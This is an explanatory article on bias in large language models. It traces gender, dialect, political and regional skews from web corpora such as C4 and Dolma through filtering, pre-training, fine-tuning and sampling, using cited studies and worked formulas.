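# Bias in large language models: where it comes from and how it affects outputs, users and decisions

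## How language models are trained, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do tools that sort job applications or summarise medical notes. The models learn their abilities from enormous collections of human writing, and they also pick up leanings from it, such as a tendency to describe engineers as men or to favour the outlook of the countries that produce most of the text. Researchers call a leaning a bias when it departs systematically from some standard. Much of the disagreement in the field arises because researchers have different standards in mind.

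### From corpus to assistant

Training begins with a corpus, a very large body of text taken mainly from the web. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released the corpus for its Olmo 3 models, along with every intermediate version, so they are a convenient guide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), from which the developers drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. They removed duplicates, added academic papers and repeated higher-quality documents. Choices like these can add to a bias, such as women appearing less often than men in much training text, because they determine whose writing the model is trained on and how often.

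In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, it lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the next token and the rest is the text before it. This trains the model to predict stereotypes in the text the same way it predicts facts. If "she" follows a sentence about an engineer in a fifth of cases, the best prediction gives "she" a probability of one fifth. Pre-training could still add bias that isn't in the text, wherever the model gives a common pattern a higher probability than its frequency warrants.

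The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Its leanings are in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, and every later version starts from them. Ettinger and colleagues finished training their base model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, in which they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A recent base model has therefore been trained on some assistant-like text, and its leanings do not purely reflect the web.

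Fine-tuning, which papers often call post-training or alignment, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. This stage could pass on the assumptions of whoever wrote the examples, and the writer is now often another language model. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the developer trains the model to favour the better answers. Many developers do this through a reward model, a second model that learns from the judgements to score answers; the Olmo team trained on the pairs directly. Preference training could reinforce any leaning that the judges share. The Olmo team then added reinforcement learning, largely on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

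Ettinger and colleagues used about 47 days of computing to train the base model for their larger, 32-billion-parameter version, and about nine days to fine-tune it. The shorter time does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning has a small effect, and how much it changes the model is still disputed.

The last stage is public use, when companies give the model standing instructions and build it into products. This stage could add bias when the users or tasks differ from those the developers had in mind.

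Researchers were sorting biases by origin well before language models existed. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), called a computer system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three origins:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers, and it is there before anyone writes any code. A loan program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods has it.
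- Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery. If a screen is too small to show every flight, the airlines at the top of the list gain.
- Emergent bias appears only in use. A mathematics game that rewards competition will suit some pupils badly if their culture discourages competing.

In a language model, pre-existing bias comes from the corpus and the judges' preferences. Technical bias comes from the training objective and the way the program picks words, and emergent bias comes from public use. These categories fit language models only loosely. For example, the judges' prejudices are pre-existing bias, but they reach the assistant through a reward model that also makes technical errors.

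### A departure from what?

A bias in a language model is a systematic departure of the model's behaviour from a stated reference point, which can be an even split, the facts about the world, or a norm about how people should be treated. This definition is broader than Friedman and Nissenbaum's, which requires a bias to be unfair. It is more useful for language models because it lets researchers measure a bias before judging whether it is unfair.

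Whether a model's output counts as biased depends on the benchmark. Suppose a model writes "she" for 20% of the engineers in its stories and "he" for the rest. That is 30 percentage points below an even split, but less than a point from women's share of US architecture and engineering jobs, which was 19.3% in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. (The 2025 figures average 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting October's data.) Women's share also varies within engineering, from 24.9% of chemical engineers to 11.2% of mechanical engineers, so a model that writes "she" 20% of the time for both underrepresents women in the first group and overrepresents them in the second. Stories set outside the United States would have to be compared with different data.

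No table can show whether the 20% breaches a norm. If a careers brochure should show girls that engineering is open to them, the 20% probably does breach that norm, even if it is accurate. If a text should never guess a real person's gender, every guess is a breach, and a model that guesses "she" half the time is no better. This problem arises constantly in machine translation. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I am happy", which needs a masculine or a feminine adjective in French, and either default can be wrong.

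Bias is also systematic, so measuring it requires asking a model for the same thing many times. If a model is equally likely to write a story about a woman or a man, about one in 18 sets of ten stories will have two or fewer about women. In a set of a hundred, it will almost never write twenty or fewer about women.

Gallegos and colleagues define two of these reference points mathematically. Under "equal social group associations", a neutral word $w$, such as "engineer", is equally likely whichever group the text mentions: $P(w \mid A_i) = P(w \mid A_j)$, where $A_i$ and $A_j$ are words for two groups. Under "replicated distributions", the word is as likely given a group $G$ in the model's output $\hat{Y}$ as it is in a reference dataset $\mathcal{D}$: $P_{\hat{Y}}(w \mid G) = P_{\mathcal{D}}(w \mid G)$. A model can meet both conditions only if neutral words are equally likely for each group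 in the reference data.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigned the job of software engineer to 44% of men and 10% of women.

 The same *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* figures look different from the other direction. Given equally many men and women, 10 of every 54 software engineers would be women, or 18.5%, which is close to the 20.3% of US software developers who are. So the output seems realistic to someone who counts the women among the engineers, and starkly unequal to someone who asks what becomes of a woman. (It is hardly realistic in any other respect, since no country employs 44% of its men as software engineers.)

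Two reference points can give different results even for the same set of stories. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), ten fine-tuned models each wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. The researchers compared the characters' genders with US workforce data and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. By both standards, all ten models wrote too many women. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most female to most male, every model's ranking matched the stereotype ratings more closely than the workforce data, a pattern that a count of women alone would not show. The difference was sometimes small. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the workforce data.

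Some researchers choose an even split as their baseline for measuring bias and state that choice openly. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) measures bias in models' job recommendations as their distance from a uniform distribution, and acknowledges that uniformity does not fit every definition of fairness.

### Groups, judgements and values

The engineer case is an example of social bias, which is bias about groups of people. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias more narrowly, as unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural differences in power, which makes it a moral term by definition.

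A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that need not involve any group. The textbook case is the framing effect: people rate a treatment more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Here the reference point is consistency, since the two descriptions are equivalent. Probability theory supplies another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

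$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

If the stated share rises from one half to four fifths, the prior odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the log-odds of the answer should rise by $\log 4$, whatever the text. In the base models they rose by less than this, and in most of the fine-tuned models by more. Such errors could have social effects. For example, a model that overweights base rates and is told that few engineers are women would discount good evidence that a particular woman is an engineer.

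Political and value leanings are harder to define because people disagree about what to measure them against. A model's answers on immigration might be to the left of the average voter in one country and to the right in another, so a claim that a model leans politically means little unless it states the reference point. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists a cultural bias towards Western perspectives alongside biases of gender, race and age. Giving opposing views equal weight is a poor standard when one of them is false, and facts alone seldom decide between values.

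### Encoded and expressed bias

A model can have a bias that does not appear in its answers. A bias is encoded if it is present in the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or in its probabilities, and expressed if it appears in the model's answers.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examines how the base model Apertus-8B continues a sentence about what a new graduate "wants to become" when given different first names. The word "teacher" leaned 60.2% to 39.8% towards female names, and "professional" leaned 68.6% to 31.4% towards male ones, while "lawyer" was almost even. A user who read only one continuation would not notice these differences.

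In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how expert three small assistants represent a user to be. They averaged each model's internal state over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted its average over sentences typical of a novice. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and a prompt's position along that direction gives the expertise score. They then changed only the user's stated gender, race or income. They argue that the scores reveal biases that don't show in the reading level of the answers. The evidence for this is mixed, because the overall results show no significant gender or race differences, and the gap between high-income and low-income users also appeared in the answers.

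This distinction is more often described as "intrinsic" versus "extrinsic", but researchers use those words in several ways. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call a measure intrinsic if it is based on the numbers that represent words, and extrinsic if it is based on performance on a task. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) makes much the same distinction. In this usage, intrinsic bias is encoded and extrinsic bias is expressed. Gallegos and colleagues point out that others use "intrinsic" for bias in the pre-trained model and "extrinsic" for bias that arises in fine-tuning for a task. *AI Insights* classes some measures of a model's outputs as intrinsic.

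Researchers also use "implicit" and "explicit" inconsistently. Fuentes and Mueller use "implicit" for internal scores. Elsewhere it describes a kind of expressed bias, in which a stereotype appears in indirect tasks even though the model rejects it when asked directly.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared measures of encoded (intrinsic) and expressed (extrinsic) bias across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) traces part of this problem to the test data. An intrinsic measure that correlated closely with the extrinsic ones on the same dataset showed almost no correlation on a different one ($r^2 = 0.025$). These models are older and smaller than current ones, but the same caution applies. Finding encoded bias is a reason to test a model's answers but cannot replace that test.

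### Harms and impacts

Researchers usually divide the harms of social bias into two kinds. Representational harm lies in how a text describes a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, as when every engineer in a model's stories is a man. Allocative harm (many papers write "allocational") occurs when jobs, loans, medical treatment or other goods are distributed unfairly, as when a screening tool passes over a woman's application for an engineering post. Gallegos and colleagues stress that representational harm can contribute to allocative harm.

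Wherever it falls in that division, bias in a language model can both distort the output and affect people, by shaping what users believe and how others make decisions about them. Gallegos and colleagues give an example of one bias doing both. A man who works as a data engineer asks a model for advice, and it suggests ways to find useful data sources. When a woman in the same job asks the same question, it tells her to develop her technical skills. That answer is already distorted, because it assumes without evidence that she lacks those skills. If she believes it, she may spend months on courses she doesn't need while he works on the project.

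Fuentes and Mueller showed experimentally that a single internal quantity can affect both the complexity of a model's answers and its hiring recommendations. When they pushed a model's internal state along the expertise direction, its answers became more complex, and when they pushed the other way, simpler. They then repeated the pushes while the models assessed 111 CVs for an IT post. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without a push, 74.6% with a push towards expertise and 24.8% with a push away from it. The researchers applied the pushes themselves, so the experiment does not show that a candidate's name or gender shifts the model's internal state nearly as far.

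A bias may still be useful for some purposes. For example, a pattern that misleads a recruiter might help a labour economist.

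## Bias in the training text

Pre-training fits a model to the frequencies in its corpus, so a skew in the corpus can become a bias in the model. Text becomes skewed in four ways. Some people write far more than others, or appear far more often in other people's writing. Developers collect certain sources and miss the rest. They then filter out much of what they collected. Some languages and dialects are also scarce on the web.

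Researchers have measured each of these in corpora that developers have published. Most of those corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit updates about once a month.

### Authors, subjects and sources

Web pages name men much more often than women. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and matched the names in them to Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and 21.5% of those mentions were of women. The true share could be higher, because Wikidata has more entries for men and the study counted only names with entries.

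How writers describe a group matters as well as how often they mention it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive to train its T5 models. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 also favoured Jewish people over Arabs when it had to choose, without any evidence, which of two people was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this match doesn't prove the text caused the model's bias.

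The gap also depended on the source. In C4's New York Times articles it was 4.5 percentage points instead of 7.5, and in its Al Jazeera articles there was no gap. A developer who adds or drops a news site could therefore change a bias without meaning to.

C4's sources poorly represent the range of people who write English. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where writers live, since a Nigerian business may rent a server in Virginia, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Google's patent collection contributed more text than any other website.

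### What the filters remove

Developers filter web text because much of it is spam, pornography or gibberish. Toxicity filters screen for offensive content using a list of banned words or a trained classifier. Quality filters usually score each page by its similarity to text that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. Language filters keep pages that a program identifies as being in a chosen language, such as English.

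C4's toxicity filter removed every page that contained a word on a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to sort pages by dialect and found that the filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. They also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics. In a small sample of removed pages that contained the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

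Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the same word list on their own samples. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. At those rates, women's share of all mentions would fall only from 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality filter had a larger effect in the opposite direction. It scored pages by their similarity to OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and removed about 44% of the mentions of men and 33% of the mentions of women. On those figures, women's share would rise to 24.7%.

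The quality filter is not a good way to reduce bias. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the toxicity filters had flagged, so the remaining text was more toxic on average than the original.

A quality filter also favours the topics in its reference text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and inferred from those pages who ran each site and where. They then applied ten filters to a page from each site. Keeping only the top tenth of pages by similarity to sites popular on Reddit would retain 43% of game developers' pages. Dropping only the bottom tenth instead would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower, on average, under five of the quality filters.

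Some other results were less predictable. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although organisations can afford editors. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant link between a country's average scores and its GDP. Wealth may matter more within a country. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and others tested a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on high-school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

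The language filters in particular tended to remove pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many of these pages mix English with another language, and the filters are designed for pages in only one. In other cases, the filters misclassified English text as non-English because it contained many local names.

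Developers have since begun using language models to rate the quality of each page, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This could avoid the crudest errors of a blocklist, but one model's biases would also influence which text the next model learns from.

### Scarce languages and dialects

Published training corpora are often at least 90% English (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*), although some recent developers also use a lot of Chinese. Dialects within English are much scarcer still. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English, which they call African American Language, in 12 corpora. It made up 0.12% of documents in Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, 0.007% in RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

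Even these numbers are probably too high. Deas and colleagues found the documents with a classifier based on Twitter posts, then asked three native speakers to check some of them. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the C4 documents that the classifier was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

Much of the remaining text was a poor sample of how people speak. The checkers judged that 51% of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts, including one that told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents the classifier had picked out overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this text could learn a caricature of the dialect from the few examples it has.

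Filters contribute to the scarcity of African American English. Of 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove the dialect than the mainstream English of White Americans. But the choice of sources may matter more. The dialect makes up 0.07% of documents in C4, and would have made up only 0.11% without C4's blocklist. C4's other filters had already run before the blocklist was applied, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the sources. Most of the 16 filters also scored transcripts of everyday conversation higher than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online, so filters have few to keep.

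### Following one bias through Dolma

The Allen Institute trained its OLMo 7B model on the Dolma corpus. Because both are public, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues could trace a bias about gender and occupations from the training text to the model's output (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2026).

Researchers listed 220 occupations, drew up to 100,000 documents for each from the training corpus Dolma, and counted the gendered words (such as "she", "his" or "husband") in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female occupation was "homemaker", at 84.8%. Real workforces are segregated by gender too, but women's share in Dolma was generally lower than their share of actual US workers. The corpus therefore underrepresents women relative to both an even split and the US workforce.

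The count is crude because a gendered word may not refer to the worker. In "the nurse phoned her husband", "husband" counts as male although the nurse is a woman. Errors like this pull the shares towards an even split, so the real skew in the text may be larger.

Thaler and colleagues summarised the skew in a stereotype score. For each occupation $o$, let $f_o$ be the share of gendered words that are female and $m_o = 1 - f_o$ the share that are male. The score is the average distance of these shares from an even split, over the set $O$ of all occupations:

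$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|f_o - 0.5| + |m_o - 0.5|\right)$$

The score runs from 0, if every occupation is evenly split, to 0.5, if every occupation appears with one gender only. For an occupation with 20% women, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.2 - 0.5| + |0.8 - 0.5|) = 0.3$. For one with 80% women, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.8 - 0.5| + |0.2 - 0.5|)$, which is also 0.3. The score measures how lopsided an occupation is but does not show which gender is in the majority.

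They then generated more than three million texts about the same occupations with the base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a version that also had preference training. They kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. Besides the score, they calculated how far women's share of these texts was above or below women's share in the corpus.

| | Stereotype score | Women's share compared with the corpus (percentage points) |
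|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| Preference-trained model | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model amplified the skew in its corpus. Instruction tuning more than reversed this amplification, and the instruction-tuned model came closest of the three to an even split. The preference-trained model overrepresents women in most occupations, so fine-tuning did not simply return it to the corpus's skew, even though the model and the corpus have the same score.

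In architecture and engineering, for example, the corpus scored 0.31 in favour of men, which means women's share was about 19%. The preference-trained model raised that share by about 51 points, to roughly 70%, and the score fell to 0.20. By this measure the model is less biased about engineers than the corpus, even though it replaced a male majority with a female one. In healthcare support, the score rose from 0.01 in the corpus, which was almost even, to 0.37 in the preference-trained model, where more than four in five care workers were women.

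The size of the changes still reflected the old stereotypes. Women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, which overrepresented women overall but still ranked occupations in a stereotypical order.

Some of the difference between the base model and the other two could come from the prompts. The base model finished sentences such as "On a typical day, the engineer", while the fine-tuned models answered requests to describe a specific person. Within each model, the type of prompt and the sampling settings explained less than 3% of the variation in gender, but no model received both unfinished sentences and requests.

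Thaler and colleagues also checked the instruction-tuning examples, where 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male and 39% were female. This split is more balanced than Dolma's, which is consistent with the instruction-tuned model's more balanced output. For installation and repair, a heavily male sector, 52% of the gendered words were female.

The preference data leans male, yet the model trained on it leans strongly female. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers explains this. The average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the answers that the judges preferred and 20.4% in the ones they rejected. Preference training makes a model more like the preferred answers and less like the rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women even though both sets contain more men. This is plausible, but nobody retrained the model on balanced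 pairs to test it. If it is right, a developer who checked only whether the preferred answers were balanced would have predicted the wrong direction of bias.

### Changing the text to change the model

The Dolma audit compares a corpus with a model's output but changes neither. To show that the text causes a bias, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, on politics. The team collected six corpora of similar size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and from Reddit forums sorted the same way. They continued pre-training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus separately.

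They measured the models' leanings with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives social and economic scores from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree" for the blank.

The models generally moved towards the politics of their new text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't move RoBERTa close to the extremes, which suggests that the original pre-training limits how far later text can move a model.

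Critics say the test's statements are vague and its scoring unclear, and its topics are mostly those of Western politics. Feng and colleagues therefore also checked whether the new leanings affected practical work. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using identical examples for each version. Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed, but the groups affected by the errors did. On hate speech against Black people, the left-leaning news version scored 89.9 out of 100 and the right-leaning Reddit version 88.0. On hate speech against men, the right-leaning news version scored highest, at 86.9, but the right-leaning Reddit version scored lowest, at 83.7, so political leaning alone doesn't explain the differences.

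When detecting misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the reverse. Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single version.

The gaps between versions were only about one to three points for each target of hate speech, and both models are very small by current standards. But only the partisan text differed between the versions, so it must have caused the gaps. Feng and colleagues had also removed hateful posts beforehand, so the models shifted in response to ordinary political writing that a toxicity filter would have let through.

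### When models write the text

Some of the text in any new corpus comes from machines. This began before chatbots. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and machine translation probably produced much of their English text. Now people publish large amounts of text from language models, and later models train on it. (Developers also use model-written text on purpose, particularly in fine-tuning.)

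This creates a feedback loop. If a model amplifies a skew and its output enters the next corpus, the next model starts from a more skewed text. How far this goes depends on how much human writing remains. Suppose women make up 30% of the engineers in human writing, and each model writes about women three quarters as often as its corpus does. If a fraction $s$ of every new corpus is model-written, women's share $w$ in the corpus settles where

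$$w = (1 - s) \times 0.30 + s \times 0.75\,w.$$

If models write a tenth of the text, the share settles at 29.2%, almost unchanged. If they write half, it settles at 24%. It keeps falling only if models write all of the text, to 22.5%, then 16.9%, and eventually towards zero.

Real corpora are more complicated, because most of the models people use are fine-tuned assistants, which may not reproduce the biases of their training text. The preference-trained OLMo model wrote about women far more often than its corpus did. Its output would make women more common in the next corpus, at least in most occupations, but could also strengthen the association between women and care work. Bias may therefore compound for one group or occupation and shrink for another.

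The best-known research on such loops concerns model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output drift away from the original text. In experiments with language models, vocabulary, grammar and meaning all became less varied from one generation to the next. This would tend to hurt whatever was already rare, such as a scarce dialect, because a model's output may contain few or no examples of it.

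*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) applies the idea to social bias, using biographies. In one condition, a model trains repeatedly on human-written biographies. In the other, each model writes new biographies, and the next model trains on them, starting from a fresh copy of the base model. This design separates the effect of the text from the effect of longer training. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as "bias amplification". However, this is a harsher test than training on web text, because people keep adding their own writing to the web.

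How much this matters for current models is unknown. Biderman and colleagues list it as an open problem and add that model-written text might hide a bias instead of enlarging it. For example, a model might leave out the open insults in its training text but repeat the milder associations, which are harder for a filter to detect.

### What rebalancing and filtering can do

Changing the training text changes the model, as the partisan corpora showed, and filters remove some of what they target. In Deas and colleagues' study, C4's blocklist lowered the proportion of African American English texts that the checkers thought reinforced stereotypes. But about a quarter of the remaining texts still did so in their view, and the blocklist had also removed a large part of the dialect. The checkers were three native speakers with training in linguistics, and they agreed no more often than chance about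 which texts were stereotyped, so an automated filter has no clear standard to apply.

A filter also cannot add text that nobody collected. A developer could train the model on the scarce text more often, but this would repeat the text's faults too. Doubling the weight of African American English in C4 would double the weight of the lyrics and advertising copy in it. Finding better sources, such as transcripts of conversations whose speakers have agreed to their use, would help more but is slow and expensive.

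Correcting one bias can also affect others. A developer could narrow the gap in tone between "Arab" and "Jewish" by using more text from Al Jazeera, but that would bring in the outlet's other leanings. Dodge and colleagues think it would be very hard to control many biases at once by choosing websites.

Nobody can yet calculate what the training text should contain to correct even a single bias. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Using the same percentages in the training data doesn't work, and no known training method reliably produces the target. OLMo 7B, a text model, shows a similar difficulty. In its base model's output, women's share was 8.5 points lower than in the corpus, so a developer might set their share of the corpus 8.5 points above the target to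 compensate. But instruction tuning then raised the share in the output by 19 points, and preference training raised it by another 17.

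## How pre-training turns patterns in text into preferences

The base model trained on Dolma wrote about women even less often than the text in Dolma does. Prediction alone shouldn't cause this, so the extra skew could come from how the model learns, how a program turns its probabilities into words, or how researchers count those words.

### Why prediction copies frequencies

Suppose that "he" follows a certain phrase 80% of the time in the training text, and "she" follows it the other 20%. If the model gives "he" a probability of $q$ and "she" the remaining $1-q$, its average loss on that phrase is

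$$L(q) = -0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q).$$

The loss is lowest where $0.8/q = 0.2/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.8$. Using natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 if the model gives both words an even chance and 0.64 if it gives "he" 95%. If the model gave "she" zero probability, its loss would be infinite as soon as "she" appeared. For this reason, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this loss as a measure of coverage, because a model has to give some probability to everything the text contains to score well. Pre-training therefore penalises a model for either exaggerating or softening a stereotype.

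*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument. If scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would reduce its loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained base model should therefore be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the continuations it gives an 80% probability turn out to be right. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuned models may not be, because their training rewards more than prediction.

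A calibrated model can still be biased, because calibration is an average. If "he" follows one phrase 70% of the time and an equally common phrase 90% of the time, a model that gives "he" 80% after both is calibrated but wrong about both. Such errors are probably most common after rare phrases, because the model has to rely on similar ones. Errors can also build up over a long text. In training, the model always continues human writing, but when it generates a story, it continues its own. If it opens slightly too many stories with scenes typical of stories about men, "he" becomes more likely in the rest of those stories.

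### How the choice of words amplifies a skew

A language model only produces probabilities. A separate program, the sampler, uses them to pick each word. If the sampler draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, "he" follows the example phrase 80% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, which is known as greedy decoding, "he" follows every time, even though the model hasn't changed.

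Most products use something in between. One common setting is the temperature $T$, which changes each word's probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the 80% becomes 88%, and at 0.5 it becomes 94%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%. A 90% total would keep both words in an 80–20 split but remove "she" wherever "he" has a probability of 92%.

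In practice, the effect on ordinary models can be small. In the Dolma study, Thaler and colleagues tried four sampling settings, including top-p and a temperature of 0.7, and the choice mattered little. None of the four was greedy decoding. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested greedy decoding on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote stories about people in 60 occupations. The share of stories about women rose only from 78.6% at a temperature of 1 to 81.7% with greedy decoding. An average like this can hide larger changes within occupations. If half the occupations went from 60% women to 100%, and the other half from 40% to none, the average would stay at 50% while every occupation became completely one-sided.

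Sampling matters much more in diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step. Che and colleagues measured the probability that one of these models, LLaDA, assigned to a female protagonist before it had filled in any blanks. For a story about a manager, the probability was 66%, but only 21% of the stories finished with the default sampler had a female protagonist.

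Two things cause this. The default sampler proposes a word for every blank, keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities and tries the other blanks again later. If "she" has a probability of 40%, the sampler proposes it 40% of the time but is then less likely to keep it than "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier word by about 2.3, which would reduce the share of "she" from 40% to 22%. The effect favours whichever gender is more likely, so it can't explain why a manager who was likely to be female became a man.

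The other cause is the order in which the sampler fills the blanks. It starts with the ones it can predict most confidently, and in these models the resulting context leaned male before any pronoun appeared. In occupations where LLaDA's probabilities were roughly even, 55% of the stories had male protagonists when the sampler filled one blank per step, and 80% did when it filled four. Choosing the protagonist's gender first, in proportion to the model's probabilities, kept men's share at 51–52% even with four blanks per step. Developers who speed up such a model by filling more blanks per step could therefore make it more biased without retraining it.

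None of this explains the extra skew in the Dolma study, because OLMo 7B is an ordinary model and its sampling settings had little effect. Some of the skew may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues discarded generated texts that contained words for both genders. If every text had two gendered words, each with an independent 80% chance of being male, 64% of texts would be all male and 4% all female, so men would account for 94% of the remaining texts. The effect is much weaker in real texts, where the gendered words usually refer to the same person, but it would still increase the measured skew.

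### Learning the easy pattern first

A model can also amplify a skew as it learns. Researchers first studied this in programs that classify images. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term "bias amplification" to work by Zhao and others on recognising situations in photographs. Bias amplification is the difference between the bias in a model's output and the bias in its training data, so a model that exactly reproduces the bias in its data has an amplification of zero.

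To find out when amplification occurs, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial biases. They divided ordinary pictures into two arbitrary classes, positive and negative. In one version, they inverted the colours of 80% of the negative pictures and 20% of the positive ones. Inversion then predicted the class correctly 80% of the time, although it had nothing to do with what the picture showed. A classifier that used only this cue would label every inverted picture negative, so 80% in the data would again become 100% in the predictions.

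Early in training, the classifiers came close to doing this. They soon became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but remained inaccurate on the exceptions. Amplification fell as they learned to recognise the objects in the pictures. Hall and colleagues then had the classifiers predict whether a picture was inverted, with the object as the misleading cue. This time, the early predictions were less biased than the data. The classifiers seem to have learned whichever cue was easier and amplified the bias only when that cue was group membership.

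Amplification was lowest in medium-sized classifiers. Hall and colleagues suspect that smaller ones can't learn the harder cue, while larger ones learn both cues and use group membership to make their predictions more confident.

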